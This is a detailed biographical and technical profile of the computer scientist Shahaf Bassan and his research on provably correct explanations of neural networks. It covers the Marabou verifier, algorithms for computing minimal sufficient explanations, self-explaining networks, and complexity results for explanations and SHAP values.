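# Shahaf Bassan: career and research on provable explanations of machine learning models

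## Education, posts, collaborators and the question he works on

Shahaf Bassan is a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He studies how to explain what machine learning models do, particularly with explanations that come with a mathematical proof. Most of his papers concern neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons) whose settings are learned from data. A network that labels a photograph outputs no reason for the label, and its settings, often millions of numbers, do not help a person see which parts of the photograph mattered.

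Researchers have built many tools to explain a neural network's outputs. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input and uses that model to explain the output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the input's features (a feature is one component of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age). As commonly used, both are heuristic methods: they score or select features without proving that the explanation is correct. Bassan works on algorithms that prove their explanations correct, and on theorems about how much computation such proofs need.

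### Career

Bassan has done all his university studies at the Hebrew University, where he took a bachelor's degree in computer science and physics between 2017 and 2020. His February 2026 CV also lists a job as a software engineer in 2019–2020 at Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, where he helped build a large new feature called Fiverr for Business.

He then did a master's degree in 2021 and 2022, with Jeff Rosenschein as adviser and Yossi Adi as co-adviser. It had little to do with explanation. The three published a paper at Interspeech 2022, a speech processing conference, on using the errors of predictive models to divide symbolic music (music stored as notes, not as sound) into segments.

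Bassan moved to explainable AI (XAI) shortly before he began his doctorate under Guy Katz in January 2023. He and Katz had posted *Towards Formal XAI* in October 2022, proposing a way to compute small explanations with proofs (Bassan and Katz, 2022). In the summer of 2023, he was an intern at IBM Research, where he worked on networks that learn during training to explain themselves. The internship led to two papers.

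Bassan appears to be still working on his doctorate. IARCS's *Formal XAI* (2025), the notice for a talk he gave to an Indian verification seminar in June 2025, describes him as a senior PhD student. No finished thesis or new post has come to light since. The most recent evidence is *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, November 2026), which lists the Hebrew University as his only affiliation. This is weak evidence, because an affiliation can be out of date and does not show whether he is a student or a graduate who has stayed on.

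### Katz's group and the Marabou verifier

Katz joined the Hebrew University in 2018 after a postdoctoral position at Stanford with Clark Barrett. His group works on neural network verification, which means proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a given set, or finding an input that violates it. The classic property is robustness. If a network labels a photograph "panda", for example, robustness means that no small change to the pixels, within a stated limit, will change the label. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many altered photographs to try.

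A verifier is a program that answers questions, called queries, about a network. Bassan and Katz define a query as a network, a condition on its input and a condition on its output. The verifier must decide whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. To prove that a property holds, the user therefore writes an output condition that describes a violation of it. If the verifier finds an input that meets both conditions, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the first condition.

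Katz, Huang and colleagues first presented the group's own verifier, Marabou, in *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. Bassan and 16 others wrote *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), which describes the second version. Marabou treats a network as a long list of constraints on numbers. Most of these are linear equations, which computers handle well. The harder constraints typically come from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero but not across it.

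Marabou deals with this in stages:

- It works out upper and lower bounds on the value that each neuron can take. Where the bounds show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU turns into an ordinary linear equation.
- For a ReLU that stays undecided, it splits the problem into two cases, one for each side of zero, and tightens the bounds again in each case.
- It continues until it finds an input that satisfies everything or has ruled out every case.

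With *n* undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ cases, so verification time depends mostly on how many the bounds eliminate. When Marabou finds that no violation exists, it can also write out a certificate, which a separate program checks step by step. This check matters if the result is to be called a proof, because a verifier is a large program and may have bugs. In the 2024 version, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features and not, for example, with its parallel mode. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou came second overall in the field's annual competition in 2023, and first among verifiers that run on ordinary processors.

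Verifying a neural network is NP-complete in general, so no algorithm solves every case quickly unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Verifiers have still improved in practice. In *Formal XAI*, the slides for his June 2025 talk, Bassan wrote that they could handle fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 and about 10 million in 2023–2025, but that they still did not apply to state-of-the-art models. Speed also depends on how many features are free to vary. Bassan and Katz observed that queries ran quickly when all features but one were fixed, and that the verifier slowed down as more were freed. Explanations need the slower queries because a short explanation leaves most features free.

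### Co-authors, awards and talks

Katz co-authored 14 of the 18 papers on Bassan's February 2026 CV. Guy Amir is next with five: the description of Marabou 2.0, a paper on networks that act over many steps in an environment, and three papers on the computational complexity of explanations. Yizhak Elboher has written three papers with Bassan, the latest in November 2026. Tobias Ladner shares first authorship of the two earlier ones with Bassan and Elboher.

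Reda Marzouk and Bassan are joint first authors of two papers on when a computer can calculate Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP) in reasonable time. Michal Moshkovitz wrote a 2025 paper with Bassan and Katz on additive models, whose output is a sum of separate parts. The Interpretable AI Workshop listed Moshkovitz as a research scientist at Bosch in 2024.

More recently, Bassan has worked with David Boetius of the University of Konstanz. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bounding step of a verifier to compute lower and upper limits on a network's exact SHAP values. With enough time, the limits meet. The work brings provable guarantees to SHAP, one of the heuristic methods, and gives other researchers exact values to compare their estimates against.

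Bassan held the Federman Scholarship for doctoral students in 2023 and 2024. His paper with Amir on networks that act over time was runner-up for best paper at FMCAD 2023, a conference on formal methods, and one of the IBM papers was runner-up at ICSBT 2025. His first paper on complexity was a "spotlight" at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, and ICML named him an outstanding reviewer in 2025. He was a teaching assistant in data structures and algorithms from 2021 to 2023. According to the CV, he ranked first among all the university's computer science and engineering teachers in the 2022 and 2023 student surveys. Since 2021 he has also taught programming as a volunteer for Tech2Peace, an organisation that brings Israelis and Palestinians together through technology.

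Most of Bassan's invited talks have had similar titles about whether formal methods can explain machine learning models. He gave the talk at IBM Research in Haifa in 2023, at Bosch's AI centre in Haifa in 2024 and at King's College London in 2025. His keynote in Toulouse in June 2023 also covered verification. His CV lists a second keynote, at a Copenhagen workshop on the theory of explainable AI in December 2025. The programme from ELLIS (2025), the European research network behind the workshop, lists it as a half-hour talk alongside others and does not call it a keynote.

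He also helps organise the Theory of Interpretable AI Seminar, which meets online once a month. Moshkovitz, Suraj Srinivas and Tim van Erven started it in 2024 to build theoretical foundations for the field and a community around them. Bassan joined the organisers in 2025 and spoke there that October on the complexity of explaining models.

### His stated views

Bassan's few public statements all concern the reliability of explanations. On his homepage, he writes that some of the strongest current approaches "still rely on 'hand-waving' arguments" and are hard to trust fully because they lack formal guarantees. The 2025 slides put this more bluntly: "If we can't trust the explainer, we can't trust the model."

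Taken literally, the line on the slide claims too much, because a hospital can test a model on thousands of new patients and trust it on that record without an explainer. The argument works better against people who rely on explanations. If a doctor accepts a model's diagnosis because a tool highlighted the right part of the scan, but the tool was wrong about what the model used, the doctor's confidence has no basis. The organisers of the Copenhagen workshop also warned of explanations that are persuasive but incorrect.

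A proof rules out only that error. It can certify that certain pixels determine a network's output, but a doctor has to judge whether those pixels are a good medical reason for the diagnosis. The network may well be relying on something irrelevant.

Bassan has made no known public statement on AI risk or AI governance, and his homepage, CV and slides do not mention either. The closest is a sentence in the introduction to the 2022 paper, where Bassan and Katz write that heuristic explanations might fail to meet the regulatory guidelines of the European Union, the US government and the OECD. They give this as a reason for wanting proofs and do not argue for any rule.

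### What counts as an explanation

Proving that an explanation is correct requires a precise definition of what makes it correct, and nearly all of Bassan's work starts from the same one. A set S of features is a *sufficient explanation* of a model's output h(x) on an input x if fixing those features at their values in x guarantees the same output, whatever allowed values the other features take. Formally, h(z) = h(x) for every allowed input z that agrees with x on the features in S. Some papers use the terms "sufficient reason" or "abductive explanation" for the same thing.

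One example is a model with three features, x1, x2 and x3, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when x3 = 1, or when x1 and x2 are both 1, and otherwise outputs 0. The input to explain is (1,1,1), for which the output is 1. Bassan and Katz use a small network with three such features as their running example and find the same explanations in it.

The set {x1, x2} is sufficient because the model outputs 1 on both inputs with x1 = x2 = 1, which are (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). The set {x3} is also sufficient because the model outputs 1 on all four inputs with x3 = 1. The set {x1} is not sufficient because the model outputs 0 on (1,0,0), which also has x1 = 1.

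With three features, there are few enough inputs to list by hand. For an image with hundreds of pixels, this is infeasible, so a verifier is needed. To check {x1, x2}, the verifier fixes x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and searches for an input with output 0. If it proves that there is none, the explanation is sufficient. The same check for {x1} returns (1,0,0) as a counterexample.

Sufficiency alone is too easy to achieve, because the set of all features always has it. An explanation should also be short, and there are two standards for that:

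- An explanation is *subset-minimal* if nothing can go without the loss of sufficiency. {x1, x2} meets this standard. Drop x1 and the input (0,1,0) gives 0; drop x2 and (1,0,0) does.
- An explanation is *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient explanation is smaller. {x3} meets this standard, as it has one feature and the empty set is not sufficient.

So {x1, x2} is twice as long as it needs to be, even though neither feature can be dropped from it. Checking its features one at a time would never reveal the shorter answer, which shares no feature with it. That is why the second standard is much harder to meet, and Refaeli and colleagues note that most work on formal explanations uses only the first. The terms vary between papers. In 2022 Bassan and Katz called the first "minimal" and the second "minimum".

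The guarantee also depends on which values are "allowed". The 2022 definition lets the free features take any value in their range. Refaeli and colleagues admit only inputs within a chosen distance ε of the original, so their proofs don't cover inputs further away. A small ε makes short explanations easier to find but less informative. If a network's output is constant within that distance, even the empty set is sufficient, and the explanation shows only that no nearby input changes the output.

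Conversely, a *contrastive set* is a set of features that can alter the prediction when only they change. In the example, changing any single feature leaves the output at 1. Changing x1 and x3 gives (0,1,0), and changing x2 and x3 gives (1,0,0), both with output 0. Changing x1 and x2 leaves the output at 1 because x3 is still 1. The smallest contrastive sets are therefore {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

Every sufficient explanation must share at least one feature with every contrastive set. If it missed one of those sets entirely, changing the features in that set could change the prediction. {x3} meets this condition because x3 is in both contrastive sets, and {x1, x2} meets it because it contains one feature from each.

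## Computing small sufficient explanations of neural networks

A verifier can check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ sets of pixels, far too many to check. Most of Bassan's algorithms therefore choose carefully which sets to check or reduce the computation each check takes.

Bassan and Katz presented the first of these algorithms at TACAS, a verification conference, in 2023. It runs two searches in parallel. One looks for a short sufficient explanation, and the other computes a limit on how short such an explanation can be.

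### Bounding the smallest explanation from both sides

The first search begins by holding every feature at its current value, which guarantees the prediction. It then frees the features one at a time (letting each take any allowed value) and uses the verifier to check whether the prediction can now change. The feature stays free if the prediction cannot change; otherwise, the search permanently restores its original value. One pass is enough to reach a subset-minimal explanation, because a feature that could not be freed early in the pass cannot be freed later, when more of the others are free.

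The features held fixed are sufficient at every step, so their number is always an upper bound on the size of the smallest explanation. A user who runs out of time still has a proven explanation, though a longer one.

The explanation the search finds can depend on the order in which it frees features. The earlier three-feature model outputs 1 when x3 = 1 or when x1 and x2 are both 1. On the input (1,1,1), if the search frees x3 first, the output stays at 1 because x1 and x2 are both still fixed at 1. Freeing either of them would then allow the output to change, so the search ends at {x1, x2}. If it frees x1 first, it can then free x2 but not x3, so it ends at {x3}.

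Bassan and Katz rank the features with LIME, a heuristic method, and free the least important first. A poor ranking can make the explanation longer, but the explanation is still provably sufficient.

The second search collects contrastive sets, starting with single features. It varies one feature at a time and fixes all the others, which makes for fast queries. It then looks for pairs that can change the prediction together although neither feature can do so alone. This gives a lower bound, since every sufficient explanation shares a feature with every contrastive set:

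(number of single features) + (fewest features that include one from every pair)

Finding the fewest features for the second term is hard, so the implementation uses a fast method whose answer is at most twice the minimum. In the example, no single feature is contrastive, and the contrastive pairs are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. The feature x3 covers both pairs, so the lower bound is 1. If the first search ended at {x3}, the bounds are equal and {x3} is provably the smallest explanation. If it ended at {x1, x2}, the user knows only that the explanation is at most twice as long as necessary.

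Three additions save queries:

- The searches share results. Once the second search finds that x is contrastive alone, the first keeps x without testing it.
- The first search frees a whole batch of unimportant features in one query. If the prediction cannot change with all of them free, it cannot change with only some of them free. If it can change, a binary search finds the first feature that has to stay.
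- When the verifier returns a counterexample, the search fixes the free features at the counterexample's values and varies the remaining ones singly. These queries are fast, and a feature that changes the prediction in one of them has to stay in the explanation.

Bassan and Katz ran their 2023 tests on two small networks, each with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. One read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and the other recognised clothes from Fashion-MNIST. From each dataset they took the 100 images on which the network was least confident, partly because such images tend to have longer explanations, and they set a time limit of one hour.

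They compared their method with their re-implementation of an earlier verifier-based method by Alexey Ignatiev and colleagues. On MNIST, their method had settled 40.4% more features by the end of the hour, and its explanations were 9.7% smaller. The average ratio of the upper to the lower bound on the smallest explanation's size was 1.61 on MNIST and 1.19 on Fashion-MNIST, so the explanations were provably not far from the smallest. However, the method often failed to finish within an hour, even with 40 hidden neurons. Treating groups of neighbouring pixels as single features removed the timeouts and gave explanations that looked simpler but included more pixels.

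### Systems that act over many steps

A network that steers a robot makes a decision at every step, and each decision affects its next input. An explanation of k steps is a list of feature sets, one per step, that together force the same sequence of actions. The obvious way to check such a list is to join k copies of the network into one and run the usual algorithm. Each query then involves a network k times as large, and verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

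*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that uses one copy of the network at a time. It starts by holding every feature of every step fixed, then goes through the steps in order, freeing the features it can. When it reaches step i, the sets it has already chosen guarantee the earlier actions, and all features of the later steps are still fixed, so if any action changes, the action at step i must change first. The query therefore needs the rules that link successive states, but only the network's decision at step i.

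The links between steps can shorten an explanation. Suppose the three-feature model acts twice and x3 cannot change between steps. Fixing x3 at step 1 then fixes it at step 2 too, so the set for step 2 can be empty. An algorithm that explained each step separately would list x3 twice.

The method computes the smallest explanation from contrastive sets, which are sets of features that could change the action if altered. It finds such a set at one step, then works backwards to check whether the preceding steps could lead to that change. If no permitted history does, it drops the set. If the change also requires altering features at earlier steps, it adds those features to the set. The smallest explanation is the smallest collection of features that includes at least one from every contrastive set.

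The tests used agents trained by trial and reward. In GridWorld, an agent with two hidden layers of 8 neurons crosses a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. In TurtleBot, a network with two layers of 32 neurons steers a small robot. The paper compares the methods on 931 GridWorld runs and 647 TurtleBot runs, with a limit of three hours per step:

| Task and goal | All steps in one query | New method |
|---|---|---|
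| GridWorld, subset-minimal | 98% solved, 304 s | 99.7% solved, 1 s |
| GridWorld, smallest | 29.8% solved, 405 s | 99.7% solved, 39 s |
| TurtleBot, subset-minimal | 91.2% solved, 1,084 s | 97.1% solved, 764 s |
| TurtleBot, smallest | 27.1% solved, 2,228 s | 96.8% solved, 267 s |

The times are averages over solved runs only, so they make the joined network look faster than it was, since it failed on most runs when the goal was the smallest explanation. The gain was modest for subset-minimal explanations of TurtleBot. In one eight-step GridWorld run, five of the 64 input values were enough to determine the whole path. They were part of the agent's location at the start and one sensor reading at step 6. LIME and SHAP often gave insufficient explanations when limited to the same size, and did worse on longer runs.

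### Explaining a smaller network first

Every query in these methods still involves the full network at least once. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) replace the full network with a smaller, abstract one, built by merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs in question. Merging introduces error, so the abstract network outputs a range for each class instead of a single score, and this range is guaranteed to contain the original network's score.

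A set of features is sufficient for the abstract network if, with those features held fixed, the lowest score of the predicted class is at least as high as the highest score of any other class. The same set is then sufficient for the original network, because the original scores lie inside the abstract network's ranges. A set that is sufficient for the original network may not be sufficient for the abstract one, because merging widens the ranges.

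The paper shows this on a toy network with three inputs that predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 held fixed, the abstract network gives class 2 a range of 31 to 59 and class 1 a range of 12 to 28. The ranges do not overlap, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 held fixed, the ranges are 17 to 59 and 4 to 28, which overlap, so the abstract network cannot show whether feature 3 is sufficient alone. Splitting one neuron off from the merged group narrows the ranges to 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap, and this proves that feature 3 is sufficient alone.

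The full algorithm automates this. When a query on the abstract network fails, the algorithm runs the counterexample through the original network. If the prediction changes there too, the feature must stay in the explanation. If it does not, the merging caused the failure, and the algorithm splits some neurons and tries again. At worst it returns to the original network, so it ends at the same subset-minimal explanation as the ordinary one-feature-at-a-time search. On the way it produces a series of longer explanations, each already proven sufficient.

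Abstraction cut the average time per image on MNIST from 208 to 122 seconds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the time fell from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds, and on the traffic signs of GTSRB it fell from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds, which is still nearly three hours. With a limit of 100 seconds, the average MNIST explanation had 204 pixels with abstraction and 409 without it.

The paper also tested Anchors and SIS, two heuristic methods that look for sufficient sets without a verifier. On each of the three datasets, at most 25% of either method's explanations were sufficient, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 0%. Neither method was designed to guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every allowed input, as the test required, but the results show that their explanations can't be treated as guarantees.

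### Discarding features in batches

Testing features one at a time is slow, but testing them separately in parallel can free features that are not safe to free together. In the three-feature model, either x1 or x3 can be freed alone, but freeing both lets the output change. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a different kind of verifier output. Its co-authors include Bassan, Katz, and researchers at Airbus and the French institute IRT Saint-Exupéry.

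FAME uses a fast bounding method in place of exact yes-or-no answers. For each rival class i, it computes an upper limit on how far that class's score can rise above the predicted class's score. The limit is a sum with one part per feature, so it can account for many features at once. FAME may free a batch A if, for every rival class i,

bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ 0, summing over the features j in A.

Here bᵢ is the limit at the original input, which is negative when the predicted class has some margin, and cᵢⱼ is the most that freeing feature j can add. Choosing the largest batch is a packing problem in which each rival class has a budget and each feature uses part of every budget. FAME solves it approximately by taking the feature that uses the smallest share of its tightest budget.

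In the paper's example, the budgets are 10 and 20, and freeing each of three features would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The largest share of either budget that each feature would use is 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, respectively, so the method frees the third feature first. It can then free the first, bringing the total used to (5, 11). Freeing the second as well would bring the use of the first budget to 12, over its limit of 10, so the second feature stays in the explanation.

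This step does not require an order for removing features. This is an advantage because choosing a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to reveal. FAME uses an order only when it tests the remaining features one at a time.

The limits become loose when many features can vary. FAME therefore assumes at first that only a few can vary at a time, frees a batch of features, recomputes tighter limits and repeats. Its final explanation is always sufficient but minimal only relative to these limits, so an exact verifier might remove more features.

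The comparison below is with VeriX+, the leading earlier tool, on four small image networks. Sizes are average numbers of features.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
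| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 in 185.0 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138.1 s |

FAME was faster in every comparison, by a factor of up to 25. Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations are consistently smaller, but on the third network they were larger. They also say that the 2023 algorithm of Bassan and Katz is much slower than VeriX+ and has no public code, so it is no longer the standard for comparison.

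The largest test was on ResNet-2B, a network with a few thousand neurons that classifies CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed fewer than 6 pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. For the full procedure, which adds the single-feature tests, the paper reports a lower average of 241. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. By either average, the proven explanation still contains more than half the image.

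### The reach of verifiers

In 2025 Bassan said verifiers could handle networks of about ten million neurons, but the networks in these tests are far smaller. Computing a subset-minimal explanation can take one query per feature, and the queries get harder as more features are allowed to vary. A verifier can therefore handle a single query on a network even when computing an explanation for that network is impractical.

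*Explaining, Fast and Slow* states that its method's main limitation is its dependence on verification queries, and that the method should benefit as verifiers improve. That is reasonable, since abstraction works on top of whatever verifier is available, but the method does not yet scale to the leading models. In his 2025 slides, Bassan next asks, "If we relax sufficiency, can we scale even more?"

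### Networks that learn to explain themselves

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train a network to output an explanation with each prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The paper, *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, came from Bassan's internship at IBM.

Each training step sends the input through the network twice. In the first pass, the network outputs a prediction and a score between 0 and 1 for every feature. Features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The second pass uses a masked input, which keeps those features and replaces the others. If the explanation is sufficient, the prediction should stay the same.

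Training then minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card

L_pred penalises wrong predictions, as in ordinary training. L_faith penalises predictions on the masked input that differ from the class predicted in the first pass. L_card adds up the feature scores, which pushes the network towards short explanations. Without L_card, the network could satisfy L_faith by selecting every feature. A larger ξ gives shorter explanations that are less often sufficient.

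The replacement values decide what "sufficient" means:

- Baseline masking uses fixed values, such as black pixels or the blank token that a language model learned in pretraining.
- Probabilistic masking draws random values, so the explanation should preserve the prediction with high probability.
- Robust masking searches within a set distance of the input for the values most likely to change the prediction. This comes closest to the definition that verifiers check.

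Training on masked inputs also addresses a weakness of methods that explain an already trained network. Those methods often test the network on mixtures of real and replaced features that are unlike its training data, and its behaviour on such inputs may not reliably indicate which features matter.

With robust masking, the method scaled to ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs. It produced an explanation in about a ten-thousandth of a second, compared with about two minutes for Anchors. The average explanation covered 0.46% of the image, compared with 20% for Anchors. The method also worked on BERT, a language model, where accuracy fell by less than 1%.

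The user no longer gets a proof that an explanation is sufficient. The paper instead tests sufficiency by attacking the explanations: it alters the other features and counts how often the prediction stays the same. The prediction survived for 99.3% of explanations on MNIST, 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and 80.9% on ImageNet. About one in five ImageNet explanations was thus shown to be insufficient, and the network's output doesn't indicate which ones. The rest may also be insufficient, since a better attack might succeed. Anchors did better on ImageNet, at 88.9%, but its explanations were much longer. The method also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is minimal.

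The method also reduced accuracy by 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 4.7% on ImageNet, although accuracy rose slightly on MNIST. Training takes at least twice the computation. The method cannot explain a network that somebody else has already trained, and a network trained to give short explanations may rely on fewer features than an ordinary one. The comparison with Anchors is therefore partly between two different networks.

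*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to predicting the next event in a business process, such as a loan application or an IT support ticket. On four event logs, between 41% and 81% of explanations passed a test with randomly sampled values, depending on the log and the settings. Anchors, with ten minutes per case, produced a passing explanation for 2% to 16% of cases. The study did not test whether business analysts find the explanations useful.

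Bassan lists "formal certification during training" as future work in the 2025 slides. If it succeeds, a network could learn to produce formally certified explanations of its own predictions.

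## How hard explanations are to compute, and for which models

Better verifiers answer each query faster, but some explanations need so many queries that this helps little. Since 2024, Bassan and his co-authors have studied how the difficulty of computing an explanation depends on the type of model and the type of explanation. They ask whether some algorithm always finds the explanation in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

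Pablo Barceló and three co-authors proposed this approach in 2020. They called a model interpretable if a computer can explain it efficiently. A person may still not understand the explanation, which could be a list of 300 pixels.

Most of the problems are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sufficient explanation with at most *k* features exists. The harder ones fall into a few classes:

- *NP*: every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.
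- *coNP*: every "no" has such a proof. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient for a neural network belongs here, because one counterexample proves a "no".
- *Σ₂ᵖ*: one search contains another. To find a network's smallest explanation, an algorithm searches through sets of features, and for each set it has to search for a counterexample.
- *#P*: counting problems, such as how many inputs give the output 1.

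A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. No complete problem in any of these classes has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP.

### One prediction or the whole model

The explanations described so far are local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. A global sufficient explanation is one set of features that is sufficient for every input. Formally, h(x) = h(z) whenever the inputs x and z agree on those features. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, compared the two kinds for three types of model. For the smallest sufficient explanation, the results are:

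| Model | One prediction | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The gaps in the first two rows exist if P ≠ NP. The gap for neural networks needs the stronger assumption that NP ≠ coNP, which most researchers also believe.

Trees and networks are easier to explain globally, which is surprising because a global explanation has to meet a stricter condition. This happens because a model has only one subset-minimal global explanation. To prove this, suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and x and z agree on every feature that S and T share. Let w be the input that matches x on S and z everywhere else. Since w agrees with x on S, h(w) = h(x). It also agrees with z on T, because x and z agree on the features of T that are in S, and w matches z on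 the rest. So h(w) = h(z), and therefore h(x) = h(z). The shared features are sufficient by themselves, so S and T cannot both be minimal unless they are the same set.

Freeing features one at a time, in any order, therefore ends at the same set, which is the smallest. For a network with *n* features, this takes *n* queries. For a decision tree, each check only compares pairs of leaves. A single prediction, by contrast, can have roughly 2ⁿ/√n minimal explanations, and the search may end at any of them.

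The earlier three-feature model, which outputs 1 when x3 = 1 or when x1 and x2 are both 1, has two minimal explanations for the input (1,1,1). Its only global explanation is all three features, since each affects the output for some input. This is a serious drawback in practice, because the global explanation of an image classifier may well include every pixel.

For linear models, by contrast, explaining one prediction is easy and the global question is hard. A linear model adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. To explain one prediction, an algorithm can calculate how far each feature could push the total toward the opposite output if freed, and free the features with the smallest effect first. The global question is hard because it contains the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly *t*. If the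 numbers are used as weights, one extra feature is given weight 1 and the threshold is *t* + 1, the extra feature affects the output only when the others total exactly *t*. The other features are therefore globally sufficient exactly when no selection of the numbers adds up to *t*.

### Explanations that hold with high probability

A less strict definition requires only that the prediction stay the same with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) treat all these problems as the single problem of finding a small set S whose value v(S) is at least δ. For a local sufficient explanation, v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same. For a global one, v(S) is the average of that probability over all inputs.

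Fixing more features can lower the local value but never lowers the global value. In the three-feature model with all eight inputs equally likely, the input (1,0,0) has output 0, and a random input has output 0 with probability 3/8. Fixing x1 = 1 lowers that probability to 1/4. In the same model, fixing x1 raises the global value from 17/32 to 18/32.

The paper proves that the global value is monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. A simple search can therefore safely stop when removing any one of the remaining features would take the value below δ, because removing several would too. With a local value, removing two features together might bring the value back above δ, and the search would miss the shorter explanation.

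If the features are also statistically independent, the global value for sufficient explanations is supermodular: a feature adds at least as much to a large set as to a smaller set inside it. For contrastive explanations, where v(S) is the probability that changing S alters the prediction, the global value is submodular, so a feature never adds more as the set grows. The local values have neither property. Bassan and colleagues use existing results on optimising such functions to find explanations whose size is within a known factor of the smallest. For contrastive explanations, the factor grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples in the dataset. For sufficient explanations, it also depends on how unevenly features contribute.

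For probabilities taken from a fixed dataset, computing a subset-minimal global explanation takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Computing the local version is NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a local explanation whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest.

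The guarantee in these positive results covers only the examples in the dataset, so it is a much weaker kind of proof than a verifier gives, which covers every allowed input. The results on approximating the smallest explanation also assume independent features, which real datasets seldom have. When δ is below 1, the minimal global explanation is no longer unique.

### The objection about unrealistic inputs

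A sufficient explanation must hold for every allowed input, even unrealistic ones. If a medical model's inputs include age and pregnancy, the proof has to cover pregnant four-year-olds. The explanation may then include features that are needed only to rule out patients who do not exist, which makes it longer and less useful.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study explanations that consider only realistic inputs. They pair a model with an out-of-distribution detector, a second program that rejects inputs unlike the training data. They prove that the complexity of explaining the model can depend heavily on how expressive the detector is, because a counterexample must both change the prediction and be accepted by the detector. If the detector is a neural network, finding a counterexample can be NP-hard even when the model is a tiny decision tree.

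The restriction also breaks the proof that global explanations are unique, because the mixed input w may be unrealistic. For example, if two features always have the same value in real data, either may be sufficient without the other. The objection is good, but addressing it can make explanations harder to compute and makes the guarantee depend on the detector's accuracy.

### Ensembles, Shapley values and additive models

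An ensemble combines the votes of several models. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that ensembles are hard to explain even when every member has constant size, assuming P ≠ NP. With a fixed number of decision trees, most explanations can be computed in polynomial time. With linear models, two are enough to make it hard to check whether an explanation is sufficient, and five make finding the smallest sufficient explanation Σ₂ᵖ-hard. A few deep trees are therefore easier to explain than many shallow ones, though the exponent in the running time grows with the number of trees. In general, this growth is unavoidable if FPT ≠ W[1], a standard assumption in parameterized complexity.

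The Shapley values behind SHAP have an exact definition. Reveal the features of an input one at a time in random order, and let v(S) be the model's expected output once the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is the average change in v when *i* is revealed:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summing over all sets S without *i*.

For the three-feature model at (1,1,1), with unrevealed features set to 0, x3 gets 2/3 of the credit and x1 and x2 get 1/6 each. Revealing x3 changes the output from 0 to 1 in every order except the two where x3 comes last.

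The formula has exponentially many terms, so a fast exact algorithm must avoid computing them all. Whether such an algorithm exists depends partly on how v fills in the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws them without regard to the known ones, conditional SHAP takes the known values into account, and baseline SHAP uses one fixed reference input. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the interventional and baseline values take polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and tree ensembles used for regression. This holds even when the features depend on one another through a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states. If P ≠ NP, conditional SHAP is intractable in the same setting, and even baseline SHAP is intractable for neural networks and for tree ensembles that vote on a class.

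*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives fast parallel algorithms for computing exact SHAP values for tensor trains, which are models written as a chain of small arrays multiplied together. The paper also covers binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Computing exact SHAP values for these networks takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, regardless of depth, but if width is not fixed, it can be hard even with a single hidden layer, assuming P ≠ NP.

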